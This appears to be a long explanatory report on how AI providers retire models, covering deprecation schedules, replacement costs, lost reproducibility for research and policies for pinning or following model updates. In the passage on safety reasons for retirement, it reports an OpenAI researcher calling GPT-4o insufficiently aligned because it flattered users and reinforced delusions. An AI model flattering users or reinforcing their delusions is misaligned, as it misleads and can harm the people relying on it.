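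Google at first planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on June 17, 2026. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a developer with both models in production asked which stable models would replace them and whether Google recommended using previews in production in the meantime, since the only successors available were previews. Google recommends stable models for most production use, so switching to the previews before the retirement date would have gone against its advice.

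Google gave customers more time by postponing the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. A user in *Are Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash now paid models* noticed that the date for 2.5 Pro had moved from June to October 16, and Google later kept both models until December 1. It released a stable successor to 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on May 19. Under the original plan, customers would have had four weeks to test it before 2.5 Flash was retired.

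OpenAI usually names a replacement that is already available, but some of those replacements have not lasted long.

| Model withdrawn | Date | Replacement OpenAI named | Replacement's end date | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4.5-preview` | July 14, 2025 | `gpt-4.1` | January 14, 2027 | 18 months |
| `o1-mini` | October 27, 2025 | `o4-mini` | October 23, 2026 | 12 months |
| `chatgpt-4o-latest` | February 17, 2026 | `gpt-5.1-chat-latest` | July 23, 2026 | 5 months |
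| `dall-e-3` | May 12, 2026 | `gpt-image-1` | October 23, 2026 | 5 months |
| `dall-e-3` | May 12, 2026 | `gpt-image-2` | February 10, 2027 | 9 months |

(The table leaves out replacements with no end date yet, so it makes the typical replacement look shorter-lived than it is.)

OpenAI accepts that some applications will get worse when they move to a newer model. In April 2025, Ted Sanders of OpenAI discussed whether to retire o3-mini in favor of the newer o4-mini, in a comment that Willison (2025) reposted. He wrote that it is "impossible to prevent regression on 100% use cases/prompts", especially when developers have tuned their prompts to an older model's quirks. OpenAI therefore wanted to hear from developers before deciding, and did not want to force them to "swap models every few months". It kept o3-mini for another 18 months, then shut down both models on the same day, so developers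 who had moved promptly to o4-mini got no extra time before the next move.

### The old speech voices

Some developers say that a replacement can't do the job at all. OpenAI planned to withdraw the March 2025 snapshot of its text-to-speech model `gpt-4o-mini-tts` in July 2026 and recommended the December 2025 snapshot as a replacement. One company reported in *Gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-12-15 still truncates final sentences; 2025-03-20 is being deprecated* that the newer snapshot often cut off the last sentence of a recording. A second attempt sometimes produced the full text, but the API returned no error, so the company could catch the fault only by checking the audio. Another user complained in *OpenAI is depreciating gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20!* that the newer snapshot ignored instructions to read in a theatrical style.

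In October, OpenAI announced that it would also retire the December snapshot and the older models `tts-1` and `tts-1-hd` on January 6, 2027. It recommends replacing all of them with `gpt-realtime-2.1-mini`, from its line of models for live conversation. A developer had objected to a similar suggestion in April, in *Deprecation notice* (2026), by asking what "realtime" had to do with text-to-speech. The replacement wouldn't help a firm that wants to keep a voice its listeners know, although it may well speak better than the old models.

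### Does the replacement cost more?

The developer in *Clarification needed* ran a large, cost-sensitive classification service on GPT-5 mini and worried that the recommended replacement was more expensive. The replacement did cost more, and OpenAI's later recommendation cost even more. The table shows the monthly bill for a million requests, each with 700 input tokens and 100 output tokens. The GPT-5.4 mini price comes from ChangeRadar's *OpenAI*, an August 2026 record of OpenAI's prices, and the other prices come from TecAdmin (2026).

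| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 / $2.00 | $375 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, recommended in June | $0.75 / $4.50 | $975 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, recommended since November or earlier | $1.00 / $5.00 | $1,200 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $120 |

TecAdmin suggests trying GPT-6 Luna first. On these figures, Luna would cut the bill by two-thirds, and it would remain cheaper than GPT-5 mini unless it used more than 510 extra output tokens per request. But Luna did not exist when the developer asked in June, so anyone who switched early would have had to pay more or find another model.

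Luna is also the official replacement for GPT-4o mini, but the saving there is less certain. At GPT-4o mini's 2025 price of $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, the same million requests cost $165. Luna costs more if it produces over 90 more output tokens per request than GPT-4o mini, and unlike that model, it produces thinking tokens by default. Developers can turn the thinking off, but the answers may be worse.

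Gemini users also worried about the cost of replacing retired models. Greg_G, in *Model deprecations and replacements*, was about to release an app that used Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash was better but cost four times as much, while 2.5 Flash-Lite cost the same as the old model but sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. sakoz, in *Pricing impact following the deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Flash*, asked how that model's retirement would affect prices. The reply was that there was no indication it would change the price of other models. This did not answer the question, because the cost depends on which model replaces the old one. Gemini 3.5 Flash launched at $1.50 for input and $9 for output (Devi, 2026, *GCP in May 2026*), close to the last price of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

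### Dates and names that disagree

In June 2026, OpenAI listed only the dated GPT-5 snapshots for shutdown, so a developer using GPT-5 mini asked whether the alias would survive. By November, OpenAI had listed `gpt-5-mini` and its snapshot with the same shutdown date, which means the alias is also scheduled to shut down. But its entries for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 still list only dated names. Digital Matters advises readers to assume that the aliases will stop working too. This is sensible, since `gpt-4o` will have no GPT-4o snapshot left to point to.

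OpenAI's emails and its published list have also contradicted each other, and sometimes the list has contradicted itself.

| Model name | What OpenAI announced | What conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|
| `text-embedding-3-small` | Retirement, in an April 2026 email | Not retiring, according to a correction on the forum |
| `gpt-4-1106-preview` | Shutdown on March 26, 2026 | Shutdown on October 23, 2026, in the same list |
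| `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20` | Shut down on July 23, 2026, in the August list | Usable until January 6, 2027, in the November list |
| `gpt-4o-audio` | Shutdown on January 20, 2027 | No model has this name, according to a forum reply |

The embedding mistake could have caused the most unnecessary work, because a firm that changes its embedding model usually has to reprocess its whole searchable collection. According to the forum reply about the last model, in *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist*, the real names all include "preview". In the third row, the provider may have postponed or cancelled the March speech snapshot's retirement, or one of the lists may be wrong. Developers who had pinned that snapshot would need to send it a request to find out.

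OpenAI's wording about fine-tuned models was also confusing. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) found a sentence on OpenAI's page saying that fine-tuned models "are not affected by this deprecation", although OpenAI was about to shut down six groups of them. The sentence belonged to two earlier announcements. (Digital Matters dates both to 2023, but in OpenAI's June 2026 version one is from August 2024.) OpenAI now says that fine-tuned models will stop working only when their base model is "deprecated". By OpenAI's definition, a model is deprecated on the day its shutdown is announced, but the company has since clarified that fine-tuned models will work until the base model is shut down.

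### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, then one API name goes

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and several other models in ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Willison (2025) noted that there was no deprecation period. After users protested, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, 15 days later. Customers on business and education plans could keep using it until April 3 inside custom GPTs, their own tailored versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI said that newer models had the warmth and creativity people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The share is small partly because OpenAI had made another model the default and limited GPT-4o to paying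 customers. Even so, 0.1% of 100 million users would be 100,000 people.

Four days later, OpenAI withdrew `chatgpt-4o-latest` from the API, after three months' notice. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* (2025) gave the impression that all of GPT-4o was leaving the API. VentureBeat later corrected the article to say that only the chat model was going. Programs that called a dated GPT-4o snapshot were unaffected, and two of the three snapshots were still running in November 2026.

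### Why providers say they retire models

OpenAI says in general terms that it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones. In its April 2026 email, it said it wanted to "improve reliability and simplify model selection", and for an earlier group of models it also mentioned declining usage. One developer in *Deprecation notice* called the April explanation "simply not a good enough reason", and another threatened to move to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models.

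Simplifying customers' choice of model is the weakest of these reasons for retirement, because a provider can hide an old model from new customers and keep serving existing ones. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 32K in June 2024, a year before shutting it down. Reliability is a more plausible reason, since every extra model is another combination of weights, hardware and software to test, but OpenAI does not explain how much retiring models improves reliability.

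The cost of serving little-used models is a stronger argument. A provider has to keep a model's weights loaded on expensive chips even when few requests arrive. If the servers for one copy cost a hypothetical $50 an hour, each request would cost 0.1 cents at 50,000 requests an hour, but 50 cents at 100 requests an hour. Those chips could also be running a newer model. Google gave capacity as its reason for restricting Gemini 2.5 in September 2026. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 in 2025, Engadget's *OpenAI is phasing out GPT-4.5 for developers* (2025) noted that its successor was cheaper to run. OpenAI publishes no usage figures for its API models, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4o mini was used too little to justify keeping it.

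Old models can also have safety faults. VentureBeat reports that an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" because it tended to flatter users and reinforce delusions. OpenAI did not give this as a reason in its January announcement, which left GPT-4o available through the API. Keeping API access can be consistent with Roon's concern, because the danger Roon described arises in long personal conversations, not in programs that read invoices. If safety was the reason for the short notice in October, OpenAI's rule would have allowed it, and developers would have had good reason to want to know.

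### Paying to keep an old model

OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity after a model is shut down, which answers the cost argument because the customer pays for the servers. The capacity is available only "in some cases", and OpenAI tells customers to ask its sales team. This option would suit a large firm better than the wholesaler. At the made-up rate of $50 an hour, a dedicated copy would cost the wholesaler $1,200 a day, or $12 for each of its 100 daily invoices.

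Amazon has a cheaper arrangement, in which customers share the old model and pay by the token. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026, a model stays available for at least 12 months. Customers get at least six months' notice of the end date, and the notice period can fall within those 12 months. After at least three months of notice, the model's maker can raise the price. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the higher price was $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*. At 700 input and 100 output tokens per request, the wholesaler would pay 72 cents a day for its invoices. The classification service, with a million requests a month, would pay $7,200 a month and so have a strong reason to move.

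The arrangement can give customers much more time. Amazon plans to keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 until April 8, 2027, more than four months after Anthropic retired it on its own API. But Amazon has not always kept to its minimum. In several regions, it moved Claude 3 Haiku to legacy status in October 2026 and set an end date only 31 to 43 days later. Existing customers can also lose access to a legacy model after 15 days without using it. For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* refers customers to each model's information page for the notice period, which Barking Iguana reports is usually six months but can be 45 days.

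### Long-term support and longer notice

Another option is a *long-term support* version, which a provider would promise at launch to keep available for several years while it replaced other versions. Operating systems have long had these, and a developer in *Deprecation notice* wants something similar for embedding models, with a long life and a year's notice. Operating system makers can repair an old release without changing much else, but retraining an old model would create a new snapshot, so a provider could fix faults only in the software around the weights. The provider would also have to commit chips years ahead, so it would probably charge more or offer only one or two such versions.

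The notice period for retiring a model should begin only when a stable replacement is available. Longer minimum notice would be simpler, and OpenAI showed that it is possible by giving a year's notice for GPT-4 32K, but extra months are of little use if developers have nothing stable to test. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a six-month notice period starting at the release of Gemini 3.5 Flash would have ended on November 19. Google kept the old model 12 days longer, but gave customers only 29 days' notice of the final date.

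## What do researchers lose when a model is retired?

When a model is retired, other people lose the most direct ways of checking the results of studies that used it, though some ways remain. A developer who gets enough notice can switch to another model and carry on, but a researcher can't do that with a finished study, because its results came from the old model.

### Four ways to check a result

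Researchers use "replicate" and "reproduce" in conflicting ways. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) defines *replicability* as getting the reported results again from the same data, code and model. The Association for Computing Machinery calls much the same thing *reproducibility*. Asking what each kind of check requires is clearer than relying on these terms.

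Suppose a political scientist had GPT-4o label 10,000 speeches as hostile or not, and found that opposition members gave more of the hostile ones.

| Check | What it requires | After retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the result from the saved labels | The labels and the analysis code | Still possible |
| Rerun the study and expect identical labels | The same model and serving stack | Impossible |
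| Repeat it with fresh replies, on the same speeches or new ones | The same model | Impossible |
| Test the claim on another model | Any suitable model | Possible, but not side by side with the old one |

The ability to reproduce a study's exact results is the least important thing researchers lose when a model is retired. Hosted models often give different replies to identical requests even while they are in service, so few studies could have been reproduced exactly anyway.

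Losing the ability to get new replies from the model matters more, because researchers need them to test whether a result replicates. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera argue that a replication should count as successful if it produces a similar spread of results, for instance a score within two standard deviations of the original average. They ran Gemma 4, an open-weight model, three times on a set of political advertisements and got F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. (An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1.) The average is 0.5132 and the standard deviation is about 0.0011, so another team's run should score between roughly 0.511 and 0.515. Three runs are too few to estimate that range well, but anyone who can run the model can do the check. Nobody outside the provider can do it with a retired model.

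Researchers can still test the claim on another model, and for a broad claim that may be the most informative check. But a different result is hard to interpret. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that the choice of measurement can reverse the sign of a later statistical result, so one model's labels might show the opposition as more hostile and another's as less. With GPT-4o retired, the political scientist could still see which speeches the two models labelled differently, but could not give GPT-4o a reworded prompt to find out why. The original paper may also be in the newer model's training data, which would make the test less independent.

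### The withdrawal of Codex

On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop supporting Codex, its model for writing code, that Thursday. Codex had been in free beta for over a year. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, Willison thought the free access was partly why people used it for so many other purposes, and that three days' notice was shaking their confidence in OpenAI.

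Narayanan and Kapoor criticized the decision to retire Codex in AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. They had found 96 computer science preprints written after August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. They considered this an undercount because it left out papers published elsewhere and papers still in progress, but some of the 96 may have mentioned Codex without running it. Their initial figure of "about a hundred" papers is better supported than their later statement that "hundreds" would no longer be reproducible.

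Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection was that a researcher who gets a different result from a newer model can't tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong. OpenAI had told users to switch to GPT-3.5, which they said was worse than Codex in some settings. They pointed out that OpenAI at the time kept its snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for only three months, so research on those models would soon have the same problem.

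After the criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using Codex. It did not make clear who counted as a researcher, how long an application would take or how many people it would approve, and it offered access only "for a limited period of time". Temporary access could help a team finish a paper, but it could not help a reader who wanted to check the paper years later.

### How many studies can still be run?

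Missing code and data are a bigger obstacle to reproducing a study than retired models, at least in the first years after publication. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 were fit to rerun.

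The researchers repeated experiments from each of the five studies up to 30 times, spending at most $500 on each study, and checked whether the published figures fell within the range that covered 95% of their own results. Two of the studies passed in part and the other three failed.

The table shows what went wrong among the 18. Many studies had more than one problem.

| Problem | Studies affected, of 18 |
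|---|---|
| Missing scripts or other files | 6 |
| Unspecified or conflicting versions of software libraries | 6 |
| Faults in the code | 5 |
| Retired model | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that would not run at all | 2 |
| No handling of errors | 2 |
| Discontinued outside service | 1 |

Five of the studies used retired models, although Angermeir and colleagues give the number as "at least four" in their text. Two of the five still ran in part, and the other three each had at least one other problem, so retirement alone stopped none of the 18 studies. But the original researchers could not have kept a model in service, whereas they could have fixed most of the other problems, for example by supplying a missing script.

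One of the five rerun studies, by Ahmed and colleagues, tested a method for summarizing code. Most of the study used `code-davinci-002`, a retired version of Codex, so nobody could repeat the experiments that measured how much each part of the method contributed. Angermeir and colleagues could test only the whole method, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. It still slightly beat a simpler method on Java but now did worse on Python and PHP.

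The largest gap was in a study of translating programs between programming languages. The paper reported that 79.9% of translations from Python succeeded, while the 95% range in 15 new runs was 45.6% to 55.3%. The paper identified the model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a snapshot, `gpt-4-0613`. The original team may have used a different one, and there is no way to tell how much of the gap that explains.

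### Papers that outlive their models

Biomedical papers often appear close to the retirement dates of the models they mention. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers published between January 2022 and March 2026. In 42% of the mentions, the model's retirement date fell before the paper's publication or within two years after it. In 256 cases, the model had already been retired when the paper was published. One-third of the papers on Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had retired it, probably because peer review takes so long.

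This is a projection from dates. Wolfrath and colleagues did not try to rerun any of the studies, and if software engineering is any guide, many would fail for other reasons first. But the 42% is probably already too low. The researchers collected the retirement dates in July 2026, when GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had none. OpenAI has since set one in January 2027, and the two models account for about 1,400 mentions, which could raise the share to as much as 58%. (The researchers' own method has the same weakness, because they used a GPT-4o snapshot to find the model names in the abstracts.)

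Under the July schedule, OpenAI would also shut down GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on October 23, 2026. Angermeir and colleagues used those models for at least four of their five reruns, so other researchers probably can't repeat the reruns either.

### Variation before retirement

In political science, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) studied how much results vary while a model is still available. They repeated the same labeling tasks on the same models over several months, and compared different models and versions. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that the labels varied enough to affect later estimates and their statistical significance. The hosted models varied more between rounds than a pool of human crowd workers did, while a copy of Llama on the researchers' own equipment varied less.

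Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several models with a single pool of workers, which would look steadier than several pools. This objection weakens the comparison between people and models, but not the contrast between hosted models and the local copy of Llama, which is the more useful finding for someone deciding how to run a study.

### Why a snapshot name is necessary but not enough

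Ten of the 18 software engineering studies did not specify a snapshot in their code, and 8 of the 85 papers did not name a model, referring only to "ChatGPT" or an "LLM". Without a snapshot name, a reader can't tell whether two papers on GPT-4o tested the same weights. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require the name, just as clinical studies must report the lot number of a drug. After a snapshot is retired, its name still shows which results came from the same model, but it doesn't give researchers access to that model.

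To repeat an experiment, a second team needs the prompt, settings and software as well as the model's name, but only 29 of the 85 papers gave the temperature, and 14 gave other sampling settings such as top-p. Recording the date of each request would also help. Readers could then tell, for example, whether an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4 took place during the routing fault of August 2025.

Researchers can't request an old serving stack, so even a complete record can't bring one back. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a failed repetition then has three possible explanations: the original claim was wrong, the second team used a different method, or the provider changed the system. They call a claim *unbound* if later readers can't reliably get back to the system it describes. When a provider retires a model and keeps the only copy, every claim about that model becomes unbound, however carefully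 the researchers labeled it.

### Settings that newer models reject

Researchers often set the temperature to 0, or vary it to see how a model's answers change. Claude 4.7 and later models allow neither, and Anthropic has restricted top-p and top-k in the same way. (Top-k limits the choice to a fixed number of the likeliest tokens.)

Anthropic has also removed all three settings from version 2026-10-21 of its API. An API version is a dated set of rules for what a request may contain, separate from the model. A researcher should still be able to repeat a study of Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0, but only through an older API version, so pinning the model is not enough to preserve the experiment.

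The change also makes old and new models harder to compare. If a researcher tested the old model at temperature 0 and can test its successor only at the default, the two sets of answers differ in both model and temperature. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. That may make its answers more uniform, but unlike temperature, a prompt changes the scores the model gives to tokens.

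For short labels, a researcher can get close to the old result by asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer. If the model gives "hostile" a probability of 0.7 and "not hostile" 0.3, it would nearly always answer "hostile" at temperature 0. At temperature 1, a single reply is "hostile" 70% of the time, but the majority of 11 replies is "hostile" 92% of the time. Asking 11 times costs 11 times as much, and the method does not work for long answers, because hardly any two are the same.

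### Can providers keep old models available?

Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models "for ongoing and comparative studies" when it retires them. It promised in its "Commitments on model deprecation and preservation" (November 2025) to preserve the weights of retired models for the long term, but in early December 2026, requests to retired models on its API still failed. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

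Preserving the weights is valuable because deleting them would make the loss permanent. If Anthropic reopened a model in ten years, researchers could repeat old studies by collecting new replies from it. They would have to allow for small differences in behavior, because the model would probably run on new chips and software.

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) want providers to let researchers choose an exact version, to keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and to give assurances that outsiders can trust. They knew of no provider that did all three.

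Such a commitment would also have to cover new users, because a team checking someone else's work may never have used the model. After Google restricted Gemini 2.5 to existing customers in September 2026, a team new to the model could not have gained access.

### What saved replies can and can't settle

Saving every reply costs almost nothing, and for some research it may be enough. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* argues that the underlying problem is an old one, since economists have long used software and services they can't inspect. Economists use APIs mostly to collect or encode data, and they can archive the results. Similarly, anyone with the 10,000 saved labels could redo the political scientist's statistics decades from now.

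For *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), Sarkar used a commercial host to test whether eight open-weight models gave consistent answers. In May and June 2026, Sarkar asked each model several times for the structure of the same prompts, to see whether it would return the same list of rules and conditions. By August 17, the host had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, including four of these eight, so the test could no longer be repeated on those four through that host.

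Sarkar had saved 293 raw replies, which were enough to expose several weaknesses in the study. The ranking reliably identified the least consistent model but not the most consistent one. About one in five of the items that models claimed to have copied from a prompt were not marked in the prompt, a problem that summary scores alone would not have revealed.

But Sarkar needed new replies from the models to check one finding. An earlier version of the study had reported that models from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Zhipu, were inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected that the study's own program was at fault, because it cut off any request after 60 seconds. The host had already withdrawn the models, so Sarkar could not test this and retracted the finding.

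Sarkar's models have published weights, so another researcher could still download one and run it, though not in the host's exact configuration. A similar study of Gemini or Claude would have ended when the model was retired, because their weights are not published.

### Keeping a copy of the model

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model has a copy that no provider can withdraw. The 12 billion weights of Gemma 3 12B, one of the models Sarkar lost, take up about 24 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Michaelov and colleagues recommend that researchers store a copy, because the original download can change or disappear, and record when and where they got it.

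A saved copy keeps the model's weights fixed, but its calculations can still vary with the numerical precision, hardware and software versions, so the researcher should record these and save the code too. Running the model privately also avoids the undisclosed changes that monitors have found at companies hosting open-weight models.

Running an open-weight model is often affordable. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera estimate that renting a suitable GPU for the models they tested costs roughly $0.50 to $1.50 an hour, so a ten-hour labeling job would cost $5 to $15. They found that models with 20 to 40 billion weights often performed well, while those above 70 billion were difficult and expensive to run locally. Because performance depends on the task, they recommend running several open-weight models and checking whether the finding holds across them.

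A stored copy of an open-weight model like Gemma is the best protection available for a study that uses a model as a tool, such as the one on political speeches. It can't replace a commercial model that is itself the subject of the study, for example when a researcher wants to know how often GPT-4o flattered its users.

### Do results about retired models still matter?

Some results lose most of their practical value when the model is retired. Suppose a 2023 paper found that GPT-4 answered 80% of a set of radiology questions correctly. A hospital choosing a model today needs a test of the models it can buy, and would learn little from repeating the 2023 test on GPT-4.

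Other results don't depend on rerunning the model. Michaelov and colleagues give two examples: showing that a model can do something at all, and using a model to find a solution that others can check. If GPT-4 wrote a faster sorting program, anyone can still run the program. Showing that a retired model once did something requires a record that readers trust, because they can no longer test the model themselves.

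Angermeir and colleagues question whether old results can serve even as a minimum for what later models can do. In their reruns, the code translations and some of the code summaries were worse than the published figures, though they don't know whether the models they used were newer than the original ones. They argue that if findings from a year ago no longer hold, researchers have to ask how sustainable such work is.

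Retirement does the most harm when the old model is a measuring instrument or a baseline. The claim about hostile speeches is about politicians, so it doesn't go out of date when GPT-4o is retired, and a critic may have good reason to test the same labeling method on new speeches. Studies of change over time also need the old model, because researchers often think of a better test only after seeing the first results. Facchini's yearly comparison of `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, for example, can't be repeated for a third September on OpenAI's API, because OpenAI plans to shut that snapshot down in January 2027.

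## Is it better to pin or to follow updates, and how should a replacement be tested?

A deployer can replace a retired model and carry on, and has some choice about when to do it. The invoice program can stay on one snapshot until its retirement date or take each new version as it arrives. Which is cheaper depends heavily on how quickly someone notices a wrong payment. In the example below, following updates is cheaper if someone notices within about a week; otherwise pinning is.

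### What each policy gives up

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* advises developers to pin production applications to a snapshot and build tests to run when they change versions. Pinning lets the wholesaler pick a quiet week for the change, whereas following updates lets the provider choose the date, even if nobody is free to check the results. For example, OpenAI moved `chat-latest` to a new model on October 7, 2026.

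But a pinned version keeps its faults. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test items, sending each item to each model 50 times. It counted an item as reliably improved or regressed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 17% of the hard math problems reliably improved, and a program pinned to GPT-5.4 would have missed those gains.

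People often argue that following updates spreads the change over several small steps, while pinning delays it all until one large step. Xu and Wu's results only partly support this. The table shows the share of items that reliably regressed on each route from GPT-5.4 to Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | GPT-5.5 to Sol | GPT-5.4 straight to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
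| Olympiad math | 6.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Instruction following | 8.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

On the math problems, the two small steps broke far more than the single big one. Sol lost some of what GPT-5.5 had gained, and a team that skipped GPT-5.5 never came to rely on those gains. Both teams end up on the same model, but the one that followed every update has more disruption on the way. The big jump has a different drawback: the request format and default settings may change along with the answers, which makes a failure harder to trace. (These are three models from one company, and Xu and Wu picked tests that the models sometimes fail, so the percentages would be lower on easier work.)

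Microsoft's *model versions* describes three settings for an Azure deployment: upgrade when a new version becomes the default, upgrade only when the current version expires, or never upgrade automatically. With the last setting, requests fail once the model is retired. The middle setting is a compromise that keeps a program on one version for as long as possible and then replaces that version without a test, much like Google's rerouting.

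### Two years of invoices

Suppose the provider releases a version every six months and retires each one after a year. Over two years, an alias moves four times and a pinned program has to move twice. The other assumptions are:

- A wrong payment costs $50 to put right, and a developer costs $600 a day.
- Each alias move makes 2 of the 100 daily invoices newly wrong until someone notices. The developer then needs two days to repair the prompt.
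- Each pinned migration takes five days of testing and repair, which finds every new error before any money moves.
- The pinned program is one version behind for half the time, and the newer version would have avoided one error per 1,000 invoices.

If errors go unnoticed for $D$ days after each move, the two-year costs in dollars are

$$\text{following} = 4\,(2 \times 50 \times D + 2 \times 600) = 400D + 4800$$

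$$\text{pinning} = 2 \times 5 \times 600 + 365 \times 0.1 \times 50 = 7825$$

| Days until someone notices | Following | Pinning until retirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,200 | $7,825 |
| 7 | $7,600 | $7,825 |
| 10 | $8,800 | $7,825 |
| 30 | $16,800 | $7,825 |

Pinning and following updates break even when a change goes unnoticed for between seven and eight days. That would rise to about 23 days if each pinned migration took ten days of work, or to ten days if the pre-switch tests missed half the new errors. But the time until someone notices varies more between applications than the other assumptions do. Staff who read every reply from a writing assistant may spot a change within the hour. Pinning is safer for the wholesaler, which pays without looking and may first learn of a change from a supplier's complaint weeks later.

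The calculation makes pinning look worse than it needs to, because it assumes that users wait until the retirement date to move. If the newer version avoided one error in 100, staying on the old one until retirement would cost the wholesaler $24,250, so it would make sense to move early. If a saved set of tests cut each migration to three days, four tested moves would cost $7,200, with no time spent on an outdated version. Moving to each new version after testing it is also the only practical way to keep up with most current OpenAI and Anthropic models, because each name always refers to the same version.

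### Contracts, categories and gates

Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers require a new model version to pass a check before it goes live, as they would for any other software update. A *production contract* sets measurable rules. The wholesaler's might require that every reply parse as JSON, that the total be a number, and that at least 95% of invoices be right in every field. The deployer groups the test inputs into *risk categories* by what could go wrong, and scores each group separately. A *compatibility gate* compares those scores with the contract and holds up the switch for review if any group falls short.

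The thresholds can differ between categories. In one example, an assistant that writes server code must pass more than 95% of its database tests, follow the JSON format every time and commit no security violations.

A test can block a new model version only if the deployer controls when to switch. The wholesaler can keep its program on the old version if it has pinned that version and the new one fails the test. If the program calls an alias that has already moved, the test can only detect problems in a version that is already in use.

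The 25-prompt trial on Claude models described earlier was a first test of this method. Some models returned empty JSON, and Claude Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. A contract should catch such failures, which an overall score could hide.

A fault that affects 10% of replies would go unnoticed at least 59% of the time, because each prompt was run at most five times. The researchers could not see exact version identifiers or fix the settings in Claude's web interface, so the results may not carry over to a pinned model on the API. They set their thresholds by intuition and report no case in which a gate stopped a real update. They call the work exploratory and leave open how many runs are enough.

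### How many test invoices are enough?

Suppose the old version reads 95% of invoices correctly, and the wholesaler wants to know if the new one has fallen to 90%. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and detect a real fall of this size 80% of the time. In the usual formula, those two requirements appear as the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. If each version gets its own random sample, the number of invoices per version is

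$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.10)}{(0.95 - 0.90)^2} \approx 430$$

That makes 860 invoices in all, each with a known correct answer. To detect a smaller drop, such as from 95% to 92.5%, the wholesaler would need many more, about 1,470 per version.

Comparing two versions usually takes fewer invoices if both process the same ones. With separate samples, one version might happen to get more of the blurry scans and look worse than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls using a shared sample a "free" gain in precision, available whenever two models tend to agree on which questions are hard.

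Let $b$ be the share of invoices that only the old version reads correctly and $c$ the share that only the new one does. The number of shared invoices is then

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,b + c - (b - c)^2\,]}{(b - c)^2}$$

If 6% of invoices become wrong and 1% become right, the net fall is still 5 points, but about 210 invoices are enough. If the two versions made their mistakes independently, 9.5% of invoices would become wrong and 4.5% would become right, and the test would again need 430. The reduction comes entirely from the overlap in their mistakes. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, in 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, testing both models on the same questions reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

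Kotawala also warns that standard sample-size calculators can lead people to test too few questions. Users may take a figure meant for separate samples and reduce it to account for the correlation between the two models. With three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked, this gives about half the number needed, such as 515 questions instead of 1,028.

A shared sample also reduces the amount of checking. When both versions return identical fields for an invoice, they are both right or both wrong, so that invoice doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Someone only has to check the invoices where the versions disagree. In the example, that would be about 15 of the 210, or up to 23 if the versions also make different mistakes on the invoices that both get wrong. Checking only the disagreements won't reveal errors that the versions have in common.

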